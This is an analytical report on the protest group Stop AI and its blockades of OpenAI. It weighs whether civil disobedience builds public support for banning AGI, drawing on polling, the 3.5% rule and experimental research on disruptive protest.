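# Stop AI's case that blockading OpenAI builds public support for AI regulation

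## Stop AI's demands and its plan for winning a ban

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. Starting in 2024, its members repeatedly blocked the entrances of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and let the police arrest them. The organizers hoped the blockades would alert the public to the danger of AI, recruit committed people to the movement and put the question before a jury. Critics, many of them also worried about AI, expected the blockades to discredit the cause.

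Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. The two men had met through PauseAI, a protest group that seeks a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and forbids illegal action. Reichstadter already had a long record of breaking the law in protest. Morgan (2026), who interviewed him for UnHerd, reports that he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. According to a PauseAI US statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, he and Kirchner wanted to do similar things at OpenAI, such as chaining themselves to its doors, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026) for *Pause AI and Stop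 AI*, "I kicked them out." Neither man has belonged to Stop AI since 2025.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. Stop AI expects AGI to become superintelligence quickly, because an AI that can do AI research could improve its own design, so the group sees no safe stopping place between the two. The distinction still matters for the evidence because most of the polling below concerns superintelligence, while AGI may already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company's newest model might qualify as AGI.

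Civil disobedience means breaking the law openly and nonviolently for a political end, and accepting arrest. Stop AI's usual form of it is the blockade, in which protesters obstruct an entrance by sitting in front of it or chaining it shut.

### The demands

Stop AI set out its program in a written proposal whose footer dates the first draft to August 29, 2024 and the last edit to February 2, 2025. The text fits the later date because it cites the programming skill of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced on December 20, 2024. In a notice for its members' trial, Stop AI listed obstructions of OpenAI's road or entrance on September 12, September 24 and October 21, 2024. The group therefore drafted the plan before its first blockade and revised it after at least three.

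Stop AI's demands go well beyond regulation. In the proposal, the group calls on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy existing ones and forbid anyone to build more. "General-purpose" covers anything as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the ban would cover practically every leading chatbot. Companies devoted to such models would have to disband. Governments would track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and a new US agency would employ only people who believe that controlling an AGI is impossible. The group also wants to outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to let members of a profession vote to ban AI tools from their work.

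The numerical limits are stricter still. Governments would first destroy every neural network whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about the figure for GPT-4. They would then lower the cap to 10¹² operations and phase out whatever exceeded it. Stop AI justifies the lower cap by citing Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011 with 80 teraFLOPs of computing power. But that figure measures operations per second, while a training cap limits the total number of operations. A single modern graphics chip performs 10¹² operations in less than a second. Taken literally, the cap would eliminate almost all neural networks in use, including ones that nobody considers dangerous, even though the group writes that it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI. The group is willing to accept severe damage, writing that "infrastructure collapse is better than human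 extinction."

Stop AI's public message was simpler. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) asked for a permanent ban on AGI and the closure of OpenAI. By early 2026, according to Morgan, the goal was a binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence.

### Support for what?

Any claim that blockades "build support" is ambiguous, because people can approve of Stop AI as a group, of blocking doors as a tactic, or of a ban as a policy, and many people hold one of these views without the others. PauseAI US, for example, wants to halt the training of more powerful systems but refuses to work with Stop AI or to break the law. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios, he was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. A voter can support that bill without having heard of Stop AI.

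Some of the group's sympathizers think that only approval of the policy matters. The argument comes from Roger Hallam, a founder of the British climate group Extinction Rebellion, and a commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) summarized it. Hallam counts it as a success when a bystander says "I'm all for the cause" but can't stand the methods, because the protest has brought the cause to mind and the bystander has endorsed it. Researchers on protest have tested whether bystanders separate their opinion of the cause from their opinion of the methods.

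Proposals to restrict AI also vary in severity. They include tighter regulation, a pause, a prohibition until someone shows that the technology is safe, a permanent ban, and the destruction of today's models. Majority support for one of the milder proposals is weak evidence that most people support destroying today's models.

### Four routes from a blocked door to a ban

Stop AI never published a full account of how its tactic would work. When a reader complained that the case for disruption was missing, Ellen, then an organizer with the group, agreed and said that neither he nor Kirchner had time to write it. But the proposal, the press release for the October 21, 2024 sit-in, and Ellen's commentary on that release together describe four distinct ways the tactic was supposed to work.

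Stop AI's boldest claim is that blockades could physically stop the work. The press release said that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI companies' offices and data centers, and the same sentence was still in the Stop AI proposal in February 2025. If it were true, public opinion would hardly matter, since the work would stop whether or not anybody approved. But it is hard to see how a handful of people could do this, because programmers can work from home, the computers that train the models are in guarded buildings far from San Francisco, and the police can clear a doorway in an afternoon. Ellen made the much weaker claim that a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention to the company's recklessness. On Ellen's account, actually stopping AI would require many communities to join in after the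 blockade and act together to restrict the data, labor, uses and hardware that the industry depends on.

Attention is therefore the second mechanism. The group wanted the public to know that companies in San Francisco were trying to build AGI while admitting that it might cause human extinction. Ellen added a more specific purpose, to signal to people who were already worried that they could act and speak out. Someone who privately fears AI may think nobody else takes the fear seriously enough to do anything, and seeing strangers accept arrest is evidence that some people do. For this to work, the audience has to take the protesters seriously but doesn't have to want to imitate them.

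Recruitment requires more commitment from a much smaller audience. Stop AI planned to use civil disobedience and ordinary protests to bring 3.5% of the population into active, peaceful protest. In the commenter's summary, Hallam argues that general disapproval of a protest is useful because it filters for the few people willing to join the front line, and that those people need to see an organization that gets things done. Reichstadter told Morgan something similar in 2026, after leaving the group: "This is not necessarily about reaching everybody." This kind of filter can find enough people for a blockade, but the plan also requires filling the streets with millions of people, which is a different task.

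The group's last route to a ban was through the courts. Kirchner and Reichstadter were willing to go to jail repeatedly, and at trial they would plead necessity, the legal claim that a crime is excused because it was committed to prevent a greater harm. If they won, Ellen wrote, the group "would gain legal freedom to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances" for as long as the company went on doing harm. This route depended on a jury approving of the tactic. Even a win would have achieved less than Ellen hoped, because an acquittal in a trial court does not bind the next judge or jury.

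### The 2023 poll and what people were agreeing to

Stop AI's plan assumes that most of the public "already wants AI development to stop". The group draws this conclusion from 2023 polling of Americans by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulating AI. In a September poll, 63% said regulators should actively aim to prevent superintelligence. Stop AI's proposal quotes that figure along with others from the institute's polling that year, in which 72% wanted AI development to slow down and 67% would restrict how powerful models can become even at the risk of falling behind China. If the group is right, it doesn't have to persuade anyone, only mobilize people who already agree. To reach 3.5% of the population, it would have to mobilize about one in eighteen of those people, assuming that 63% of the whole population held this view.

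The conclusion goes further than the poll answers support, however. People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want it to stop, and someone who opposes superintelligence may be content with existing chatbots, which Stop AI would destroy. When the plan was new, Ellen conceded that most Americans probably did not feel strongly about the matter yet, and that clicking an answer in a poll with a certain framing is "low-commitment". If the 63% is mostly mild agreement, the blockades have to strengthen people's convictions as well as bring them into the street, which is harder to do with a tactic that many of those same people may dislike.

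Stop AI was still quoting the 2023 figures in its July 2025 press release, and newer polling points the same way. In a US poll from October 2025, which accompanied the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% opposed building superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe, and 5% supported the status quo. The two polls asked different questions, so 63% and 64% do not show a trend, and both came from organizations that want restrictions. Still, only a very large bias could have reduced majority support for the status quo to 5%. The newer question was also conditional. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who backed the institute's appeal, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Stop AI holds that no such measures can exist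 and wants a permanent ban on AGI. The polls suggest a broad public wish for caution, but neither measured how many people would support that ban.

### The 3.5% rule

Stop AI relied on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth to show that mobilizing a small share of the public is enough. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan assembled a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) explains that each campaign had to have at least 1,000 participants and seek to overthrow a regime (not just reform it), end an occupation, or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth later observed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of its population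 took part in a peak event.

None of these campaigns resembles an effort to outlaw a technology. The US civil rights movement, a closer model for Stop AI, did not qualify for the dataset because it sought reform. Stop AI evidently noticed the problem, since its proposal calls the US government "tyrannical" for failing to protect people from AI. It then says the statistic is only meant to show the power of peaceful protest, but adopts 3.5% as its target in the next paragraph.

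Chenoweth has warned against using the number like this. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) calls it a description of past movements and reports that an uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population joined it. Momentum, organization and leadership probably matter as much as numbers, and usually come first. An overview by the activist archive Commons Library adds that the rule may not carry over to reform movements, and that nobody knows whether it holds when organizers aim for the threshold. Harvard Magazine reports that success rates have fallen from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010.

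Chenoweth's most awkward caution for Stop AI is that reaching the 3.5% threshold "without building a broader public constituency" guarantees nothing. In the historical cases, a crowd of that size was a sign that many more people sympathized at home. A movement that recruited its 3.5% by methods that put off everyone else would lack that wider sympathy. Stop AI could reply that polls prove the constituency already exists, but that depends on how much poll answers show about public support.

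The target would also require 11.9 million people, or 3.5% of the US population of about 340 million, to take part in a single peak event. Harvard Kennedy School reports that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump on June 14, 2025, which were among the largest protests in the country's history. For the rallies of March 28, 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives an estimate of 8 million, including some participants abroad. That is about 2.4% of the US population, for a cause with far more organizations behind it than a ban on AGI has.

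### Just Stop Oil and the British licenses

Stop AI's other precedent, the British climate group Just Stop Oil, is closer in method. From 2022 onward, it blocked roads and company entrances to demand an end to new oil and gas licenses. According to the Stop AI proposal, Just Stop Oil "successfully pressured" the UK parliament into granting that demand, with far less than 1% of the population. The only evidence the proposal offers for this is that the protests came first.

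The order of events supports Stop AI's case less than it seems to. The Conservative government in office during the most disruptive protests did not give way. It opened a new licensing round in October 2022 and promised many more licenses in summer 2023. The opposition Labour Party pledged in 2023 to issue no new licenses, put a version of the pledge in its election manifesto and won power in July 2024. The policy therefore changed because the government did, and Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had publicly condemned Just Stop Oil's tactics. Labour also had other reasons for its pledge. In 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed, the International Energy Agency had concluded that a path to net zero emissions required no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved.

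The protests may still have contributed. They kept licensing in the news while Labour was settling its policy, and a politician can publicly condemn a group but still respond to the concern it raised. Just Stop Oil's demand became policy, but without evidence from inside the party about why it made the pledge, it is unknown whether, or how much, the blockades contributed.

The demand was also much easier to meet. British ministers could satisfy it by declining to issue licenses, while existing fields kept producing. The equivalent for AI would be a halt to new training runs, which is closer to PauseAI's position than to destroying every model at the level of GPT-4. If a group with under 1% of the population did win, 3.5% is not the threshold that matters. Chenoweth agrees, since most of the successful nonviolent movements in the data never reached it. The British campaign did need a party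 willing to adopt the policy and able to win an election with it, and for that the opinion of ordinary voters matters more than the commitment of the protesters.

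## The objection that blockades alienate the public, and the replies

The argument over whether blockades would alienate the public started about a week before the sit-in of October 21, 2024. Ellen posted Stop AI's press release, with his own commentary, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI. Many readers there already shared the group's fear, so they mostly criticized its method and message.

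### Three objections from worried readers

The objection to the tactic itself was that blocking doors would make concern about AI look like a low-status cause that respectable people avoid. Ellen replied that he preferred tactics with a track record. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a tactic that works for one movement can embarrass another, but the objection also had little evidence behind it. In a separate LessWrong discussion of PauseAI, a critic claimed that much of the public now regards activists as harmful by default, and admitted that the basis for this was "entirely vibes."

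On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter warned that the press release was badly written and would hurt the cause. The release stated in highlighted bold type that AGI had a greater than 99% chance of causing human extinction. The commenter thought readers would notice nothing else, and that anyone who looked up expert opinion would find that only a fringe believes the figure, even among people who fear AI. The same release cited surveys in which AI experts put the chance at 14% to 30%. Ellen also objected to that range, because it combined two incompatible surveys, one of which had a serious self-selection problem.

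Ellen's defense of the 99% figure depends on the word "eventually." He argues that complex machinery fails sooner or later, so if AGI persisted indefinitely and its failures could be lethal, humanity's chance of survival would shrink toward zero. At a constant risk of 1% a year, for example, the cumulative risk would pass 99% after 459 years. The argument fails if people can keep lowering the annual risk fast enough. Ellen holds that they can't, because AGI's components would evolve to create the conditions they need, which would kill humans. Whether or not he is right, a probability with no time span sounds like a forecast for the next few years, and Ellen himself thought AGI within a year made no sense.

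Another commenter doubted that exaggeration does much harm, since Extinction Rebellion had also made claims that went beyond the science and had still become prominent. Ellen said he broadly agreed with the criticism of the release and would use it in future texts.

There is little research on how the public responds to warnings about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about the risk may not be a viable way to mobilize them, and finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings since the launch of ChatGPT have increased public interest in regulation. But experiments by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that publicizes the danger, suggest that media coverage of the risk makes people more likely to support a pause. Both could be right, because agreeing with a pause after reading an article takes much less commitment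 than joining a movement.

The third objection was that Stop AI hadn't explained in detail how its plan would lead to a ban. A LessWrong commenter outlined what such an explanation would need. Much of the outline, such as the claim that AI companies won't make the technology safe by default, could be used by any group that wants regulation. Stop AI would also have to explain how ordinary democratic channels fail and how blocking OpenAI's doors would do better. Ellen liked the outline but didn't have time to fill it in, and pointed instead to Just Stop Oil and to the Children's March of 1963, in which police in Birmingham, Alabama, attacked young civil rights marchers with dogs and fire hoses.

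### Hallam's argument, as Petillo reported it

Will Petillo, the commenter who summarized Roger Hallam's argument, supplied some of the missing reasoning. He was active in PauseAI, not Stop AI. He had attended two of PauseAI's protests and called its activities "our actions."

Hallam claims that people can dislike a method and still back the cause, and that general disapproval filters for the few who will commit themselves. He also claims that the authorities have no good option, because the protest can keep growing if they ignore it, and they create sympathy for it if they overreact.

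Petillo wrote that he disagreed with "quite a few things" Hallam says, but wanted critics to know the argument before they dismissed it. He differed from Hallam most plainly in the tactics he was prepared to use, since the protests he defended were legal and nondisruptive. He had seen almost nothing but goodwill from onlookers at these protests, and said the hard part was getting people to show up.

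Another user pointed out a weakness in Hallam's first claim. A bystander who endorses the cause but condemns the methods may have supported the cause before the protest, and may support it less now. Finding out whether the protest changed support requires measuring support beforehand, or comparing bystanders with people who never heard of the protest.

### Does dislike of the method spread to the cause?

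The user cited research on what psychologists call the activist's dilemma, the finding that extreme tactics win publicity but can lower support for the movement. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalizing property. In an early draft of the paper, average support for a fictional animal rights group was 3.07 when its members marched peacefully, 2.60 when they broke the law, for instance by breaking into a testing facility, and 2.62 when their actions were more extreme still. Support therefore fell when the group broke the law, but it didn't fall further when the actions became more extreme.

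All six experiments found less support for movements that used extreme tactics. In five, the negative reaction also reduced support for the movement's central cause. The researchers traced both losses to observers who thought the actions immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and no longer identified with them. The draft also reported that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected these tactics to win popular support.

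Petillo answered that support for a movement, support for its cause and willingness to join the next demonstration differ, and that the draft mostly measured the first. He granted that the experiment on protests against Donald Trump showed some damage to the cause, but wondered how well a result on such a polarized subject applies to AI, where public concern is broad and lukewarm. The published paper weakens this reply, because the damage to the cause appeared across several issues and was largely independent of participants' prior views.

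*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the experiment closest to a blockade of OpenAI, tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens reacted to four climate protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people exposed to the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects grew as the actions became more extreme, so occupying an office presumably did less harm than damaging infrastructure.

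Other experiments suggest that disruptive protests make people dislike the activists without reducing support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded property and spray-painted it. Reading about the blockade could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) likewise found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Samples of a few hundred, like those in the Nylund studies, can easily miss a small loss of support that the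 French study's sample of 8,001 would detect, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

The best evidence for Hallam's first claim comes from a preliminary British trial that Vandeweerdt reports in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. Vandeweerdt and a collaborator selected 100 mainstream news articles about disruptive environmental protests, gave one article each to 2,573 people, and compared them with 649 people who read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem. Support for environmental policies rose by 3%, from a baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from a baseline of 54%. Nobody knows how long the effect of a single article lasts.

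Ozden, in a critique titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that laboratory studies show every participant a protest, whereas in real life a peaceful march may get no coverage and a disruptive one may reach millions. The disruptive protest could therefore have a larger total effect even if it impresses each viewer less. But this requires the average viewer to become at least slightly more favorable. If viewers become less favorable on average, as in the French trial, wider coverage loses more support.

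Stop AI's case gets some support from Matthew Feinberg's team, which suggested that a movement with a low profile might consider more extreme action at the start and become more moderate later. Stop AI had a low profile in 2024, but warnings about AI from well-known scientists and executives had been in the news since 2023, so a blockade could draw less new attention to the issue than to the group.

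The public's reaction probably also depends on what protesters do at the door. In YouGov's *Protests* (2026), a survey of 1,140 US citizens, 67% considered sit-ins always or usually acceptable, compared with 18% for locking yourself to structures and 12% for blocking traffic. Stop AI has used both sit-ins, at the top of that range, and chained doors, near the bottom. Some respondents may have pictured a sit-in that doesn't keep anyone out, so the 67% may overstate their tolerance for a blockade.

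### Recruits and overreaction

Hallam's second claim is harder to test, because surveys report averages and the claim is about a small minority. Average willingness to join the climate movement fell in the French experiment, and Vandeweerdt found no measurable change in what readers intended to do. But if a blockade inspired one person in a thousand to risk arrest, these averages would not reveal it. If the French researchers divided their sample evenly among the four protests and the control group, each group had about 1,600 people, and only one or two of them would be such recruits. Yet a few recruits per thousand would be plenty for a group of Stop AI's size.

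The same reasoning helps less with the target of 3.5% of the population. Among 1,600 people, 3.5% is 56, enough to affect the results, although losses of support among everyone else could still mask their effect. Blockades also select for unusual people. In YouGov's survey, 10% of Americans had attended a protest in the past year, but only 3% had ever taken part in a sit-in, and the share who had ever locked themselves to a structure rounded to zero. The plan needs millions of people willing to march, who are far more common than people willing to be arrested.

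Hallam gives the authorities two options but leaves out their most likely response, which is to make orderly arrests and file ordinary charges. The Children's March worked partly because the police did something much worse in front of cameras. Mistreatment also may not reliably create sympathy. Joly and colleagues described obstructive protests to participants, with and without vigilantes intervening against the activists, and the intervention did not change how participants reacted. Police violence might have a different effect, since people hold the state to a higher standard than an angry passerby.

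### The radical flank effect

Even if blockades make Stop AI unpopular, they could help more moderate groups in the same movement by making them look reasonable in comparison. They could also hurt those groups if the public blames them by association. A change in support for moderate groups caused by a more radical group in their movement is called a radical flank effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one group, whose tactics and agenda varied between participants, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the animal rights experiment, the first group sought either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either demonstrated peacefully, or they blocked traffic,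 kept people out of meat companies' offices and covered delivery trucks in blood, with some advocating violence.

In the first experiment, one group's radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. The second experiment, on climate, used a different scale. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 when activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. If these results carry over to AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, but its demand to destroy existing models would not.

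The gains are small, and the study's design made them more likely to appear. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. The French study tested for the same effect in a much larger sample and found none.

Just Stop Oil provided a test outside the laboratory from November 7 to 11, 2022, when its activists disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest movements, had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again afterward. The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth, a pattern that chance alone would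 rarely produce (p = 0.007). The study later appeared in *Nature Sustainability*, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), published by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest.

Support for climate policies also rose, but Social Change Lab attributed most of that rise to the United Nations climate summit taking place at the same time. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less supportive of the policies, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The survey had no control group, so the summit may also explain part of the gain for Friends of the Earth, because people who followed climate news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both groups.

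Earlier that year, Social Change Lab had commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each, one before a wave of April protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, one during it and one after most of it. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that support for climate policies did not fall. The April protesters had mainly blocked oil depots, and Social Change Lab speculated that this annoyed the public less than stopping motorists. That is mildly encouraging for Stop AI, because blocking OpenAI's entrance is more like blocking a depot than a motorway.

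### Why a gain for moderates is not a gain for the ban

In AI, the most likely beneficiary of a positive radical flank effect is PauseAI, which has publicly broken with Stop AI and seeks only a pause. The effect works by making a moderate group look sensible next to a radical one, so people could become more sympathetic to a pause while coming to dislike a permanent ban more. Simpson and colleagues did not find in either of their experiments that radical tactics changed support for the movement's broader aims.

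In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the radical group itself from 3.94 to 2.99, and a radical agenda cut it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice as much. Stop AI has a radical agenda as well as disruptive tactics, so switching to lawful marches would recover only part of the lost support, and probably the smaller part. A pause could still become a step toward a ban if it lasted and people got used to it, but none of these studies followed opinion for long enough to test this.

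Even the gain for moderates is less certain in AI than in climate politics. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can tell the factions apart easily. The AI protest movement is small, the names Stop AI and PauseAI are easy to confuse, and Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI. An AI company that wanted to discredit both groups could easily link them.

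No experiment on protests against AI companies appears to have been published by late 2026. Researchers have drawn lessons from other movements, as Social Change Lab did in an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025). Its consultant Cathy Rogers recommended a diversity of tactics in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, citing the climate movement's mix of groups that try to shift public thinking and groups that press for specific changes. Stop AI might fit such a mix, but climate activists had many moderate organizations ready to benefit from the attention.

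The European campaign against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s is a closer parallel in one respect, because small groups took on powerful companies over a new technology. Members of one group dressed as superheroes and occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, a leading seed company. Public opposition rose sharply, and the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years. But mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep also made people uneasy about food and biotechnology in those years, and the campaigners could rely on Green parties in several governments to turn that unease into policy.

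## The blockades at OpenAI and the split inside Stop AI, October 2024 to April 2026

Nobody surveyed the public before and after Stop AI's blockades, so their effect on opinion is unknown. But the group also expected the blockades to bring publicity and recruits and to obstruct OpenAI for a sustained period, and there is enough evidence to check whether they did.

### The sit-in of October 21, 2024

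Stop AI meant the October sit-in to begin a continuous campaign. Under the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, members would sit down at noon in front of the gate at 575 Florida Street, let the police arrest them, and return after their release. They would repeat this until a court held them in jail to await trial.

The sit-in was one of the three obstructions in 2024 for which, according to Stop AI, Kirchner and Reichstadter faced trial. Police presumably arrested both men on October 21, which the two had intended. It is unclear how many people joined them or how long the gate stayed blocked, which suggests that few reporters came.

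The continuous campaign did not happen. The next known blockade came four months later at a different building and seems to have been the group's last. In between, Stop AI held a protest on January 10, 2025, and said in the invitation that it would not block the road or the entrance: "We just plan to hold signs." Eighteen people signed up. Four known obstructions in a little over five months could hardly have slowed OpenAI's work.

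### Chained doors on a Saturday

Stop AI invited supporters to a "legal protest" at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street on Saturday, February 22, 2025, and 75 people signed up. The group also announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Most supporters could stay within the law while these few volunteers broke it. Golden Gate Xpress, a student newspaper, reported a crowd of about 35.

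A reporter from KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, was there. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors and invited everyone who agreed to join in. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action," ran a steel chain through the door handles and locked it. Then he and several others sat down in front of the doors.

OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, and the protesters refused. Golden Gate Xpress reported that police arrested three of the five people at the entrance before cutting the chain with bolt cutters. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call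 For Doomer Rhetoric*, by communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, identifies the three as Reichstadter, Derek Allen and Jacob Freeman. Police also detained Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and whom a jury later convicted. On the way to the police van, Allen called out that other people "can do exactly what I'm doing," which was the signal Ellen had hoped a blockade would send.

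OpenAI's offices were closed that day, so the chain could have kept few people, if any, from working, and the action has to be judged as communication. The protesters could have given the same speeches from the sidewalk, so the chain added only the arrests and whatever publicity and credibility came with them. A Saturday was convenient for supporters with jobs, but the closed offices undercut Kirchner's statement through the bullhorn that they were there to try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI.

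The protesters were also there over the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher. In an October 2024 New York Times article, Balaji had accused the company of violating copyright law, and he died the following month. The medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which Balaji's parents dispute. Stop AI asserted in its invitation that Balaji had been killed, while Kirchner told Golden Gate Xpress that the group was asking for a full investigation. At the locked doors, protesters chanted "When whistleblowers die, resistance is justified."

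KTVU led its report with the risk of human extinction, but Golden Gate Xpress gave most of its article to the family's doubts about Balaji's death. Some of the blockade's coverage therefore concerned a matter that has no bearing on whether governments should ban AGI. Balaji's case may also explain part of the unusually high number of sign-ups.

### Attention, turnout and recruits

Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world." The February action got local coverage, but the national headlines came in November 2025, when a member of the defense team served Altman with a subpoena onstage. Reichstadter also credits the blockades with those headlines, which is reasonable because there would have been no trial to summon Altman to without the arrests. But the headlines were mainly about the interruption of a celebrity event, and they don't show that many people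 had noticed when protesters chained a door eight months earlier.

Other methods won attention without obstructing anyone. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, a rival AI company. Morgan reports that Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the protest, and that it inspired the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi to start a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. A documentary that the podcaster John Sherman made with Stop AI had 60,000 views before it was removed from YouTube and podcast platforms, according to Techdirt.

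Attendance at Stop AI's own events did not grow. Techdirt lists further protests at OpenAI on April 18, May 23, July 25 and October 24, 2025. Three undated Stop AI event pages, probably for the first three of these protests, show 40, 42 and 13 sign-ups. The October protest had 23 sign-ups about a week beforehand, and a press conference in November had 18. Actual crowds may have been smaller, since sign-ups in February were about twice the student newspaper's count of the crowd.

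The trial did not draw a larger crowd. On the morning in 2026 when Kaufmyn was due in court, about 20 members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that no other news outlet came and that the group had "struggled to gain traction" in the city. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice and thought many people were watching the livestream. The crowd at the sentencing in June was also about 20, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

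More people were willing to march than these numbers suggest. In March 2026 Stop AI took part in a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race. Someone involved in the protest said in the discussion of *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that the march drew people who had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. The commenter wasn't sure why.

Recruitment was also slow. Techdirt cites The Register's count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. Two of the most prominent recruits did not come to the group through a blockade. Kaufmyn met the founders at a pro-Palestinian protest and started going to meetings. Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and later became the group's leader, had seen members handing out red flyers around the Bay Area. KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026) reports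 that a priest had advised Hall to find a community, and that Hall joined in June 2025 and moved into the house where the core members lived. The blockades may have helped keep such recruits by showing them that the group was serious, but two cases are too few to establish that.

Stop AI needed recruits, but it also antagonized some of the likeliest ones, people who already worried about AI. Transformer reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped onstage at a conference of effective altruists, called a speaker a murderer and insulted the audience. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning about AI.

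OpenAI gave the blockaders no public answer. It called the police in February and did not respond to KQED's questions in December, and there is no sign that it changed its plans. A judge ordered Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, to stay away from the premises. He announced on social media that he would keep protesting, and when he went back on December 4, 2025, police arrested him for allegedly violating the order. The next day, fourteen months after the Florida Street sit-in, he was still in jail without bond, awaiting trial without the campaign that was supposed to lead to it.

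Sources disagree on whether he still belonged to the group. KQED called him a member at the time of the arrest. Morgan writes that he had left in August amid internal disputes, while Goldman quotes an April 2026 Stop AI post that dates his removal to 2025. But when he spoke at a Stop AI press conference in 2026, Gazetteer SF described him as "currently affiliated" with the group. He may have lost his membership but kept appearing with people who shared his cause, including Kaufmyn, who faced the same charges.

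### A message with less doom

Stop AI's early messaging emphasized extinction, but the group was already talking about other harms before Hall's election as leader in fall 2025. In an April 2025 press release, it announced a protest under the words "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" In the same release, the group warned of mass job loss and predicted that Altman would keep the money from AGI instead of sharing it as a basic income.

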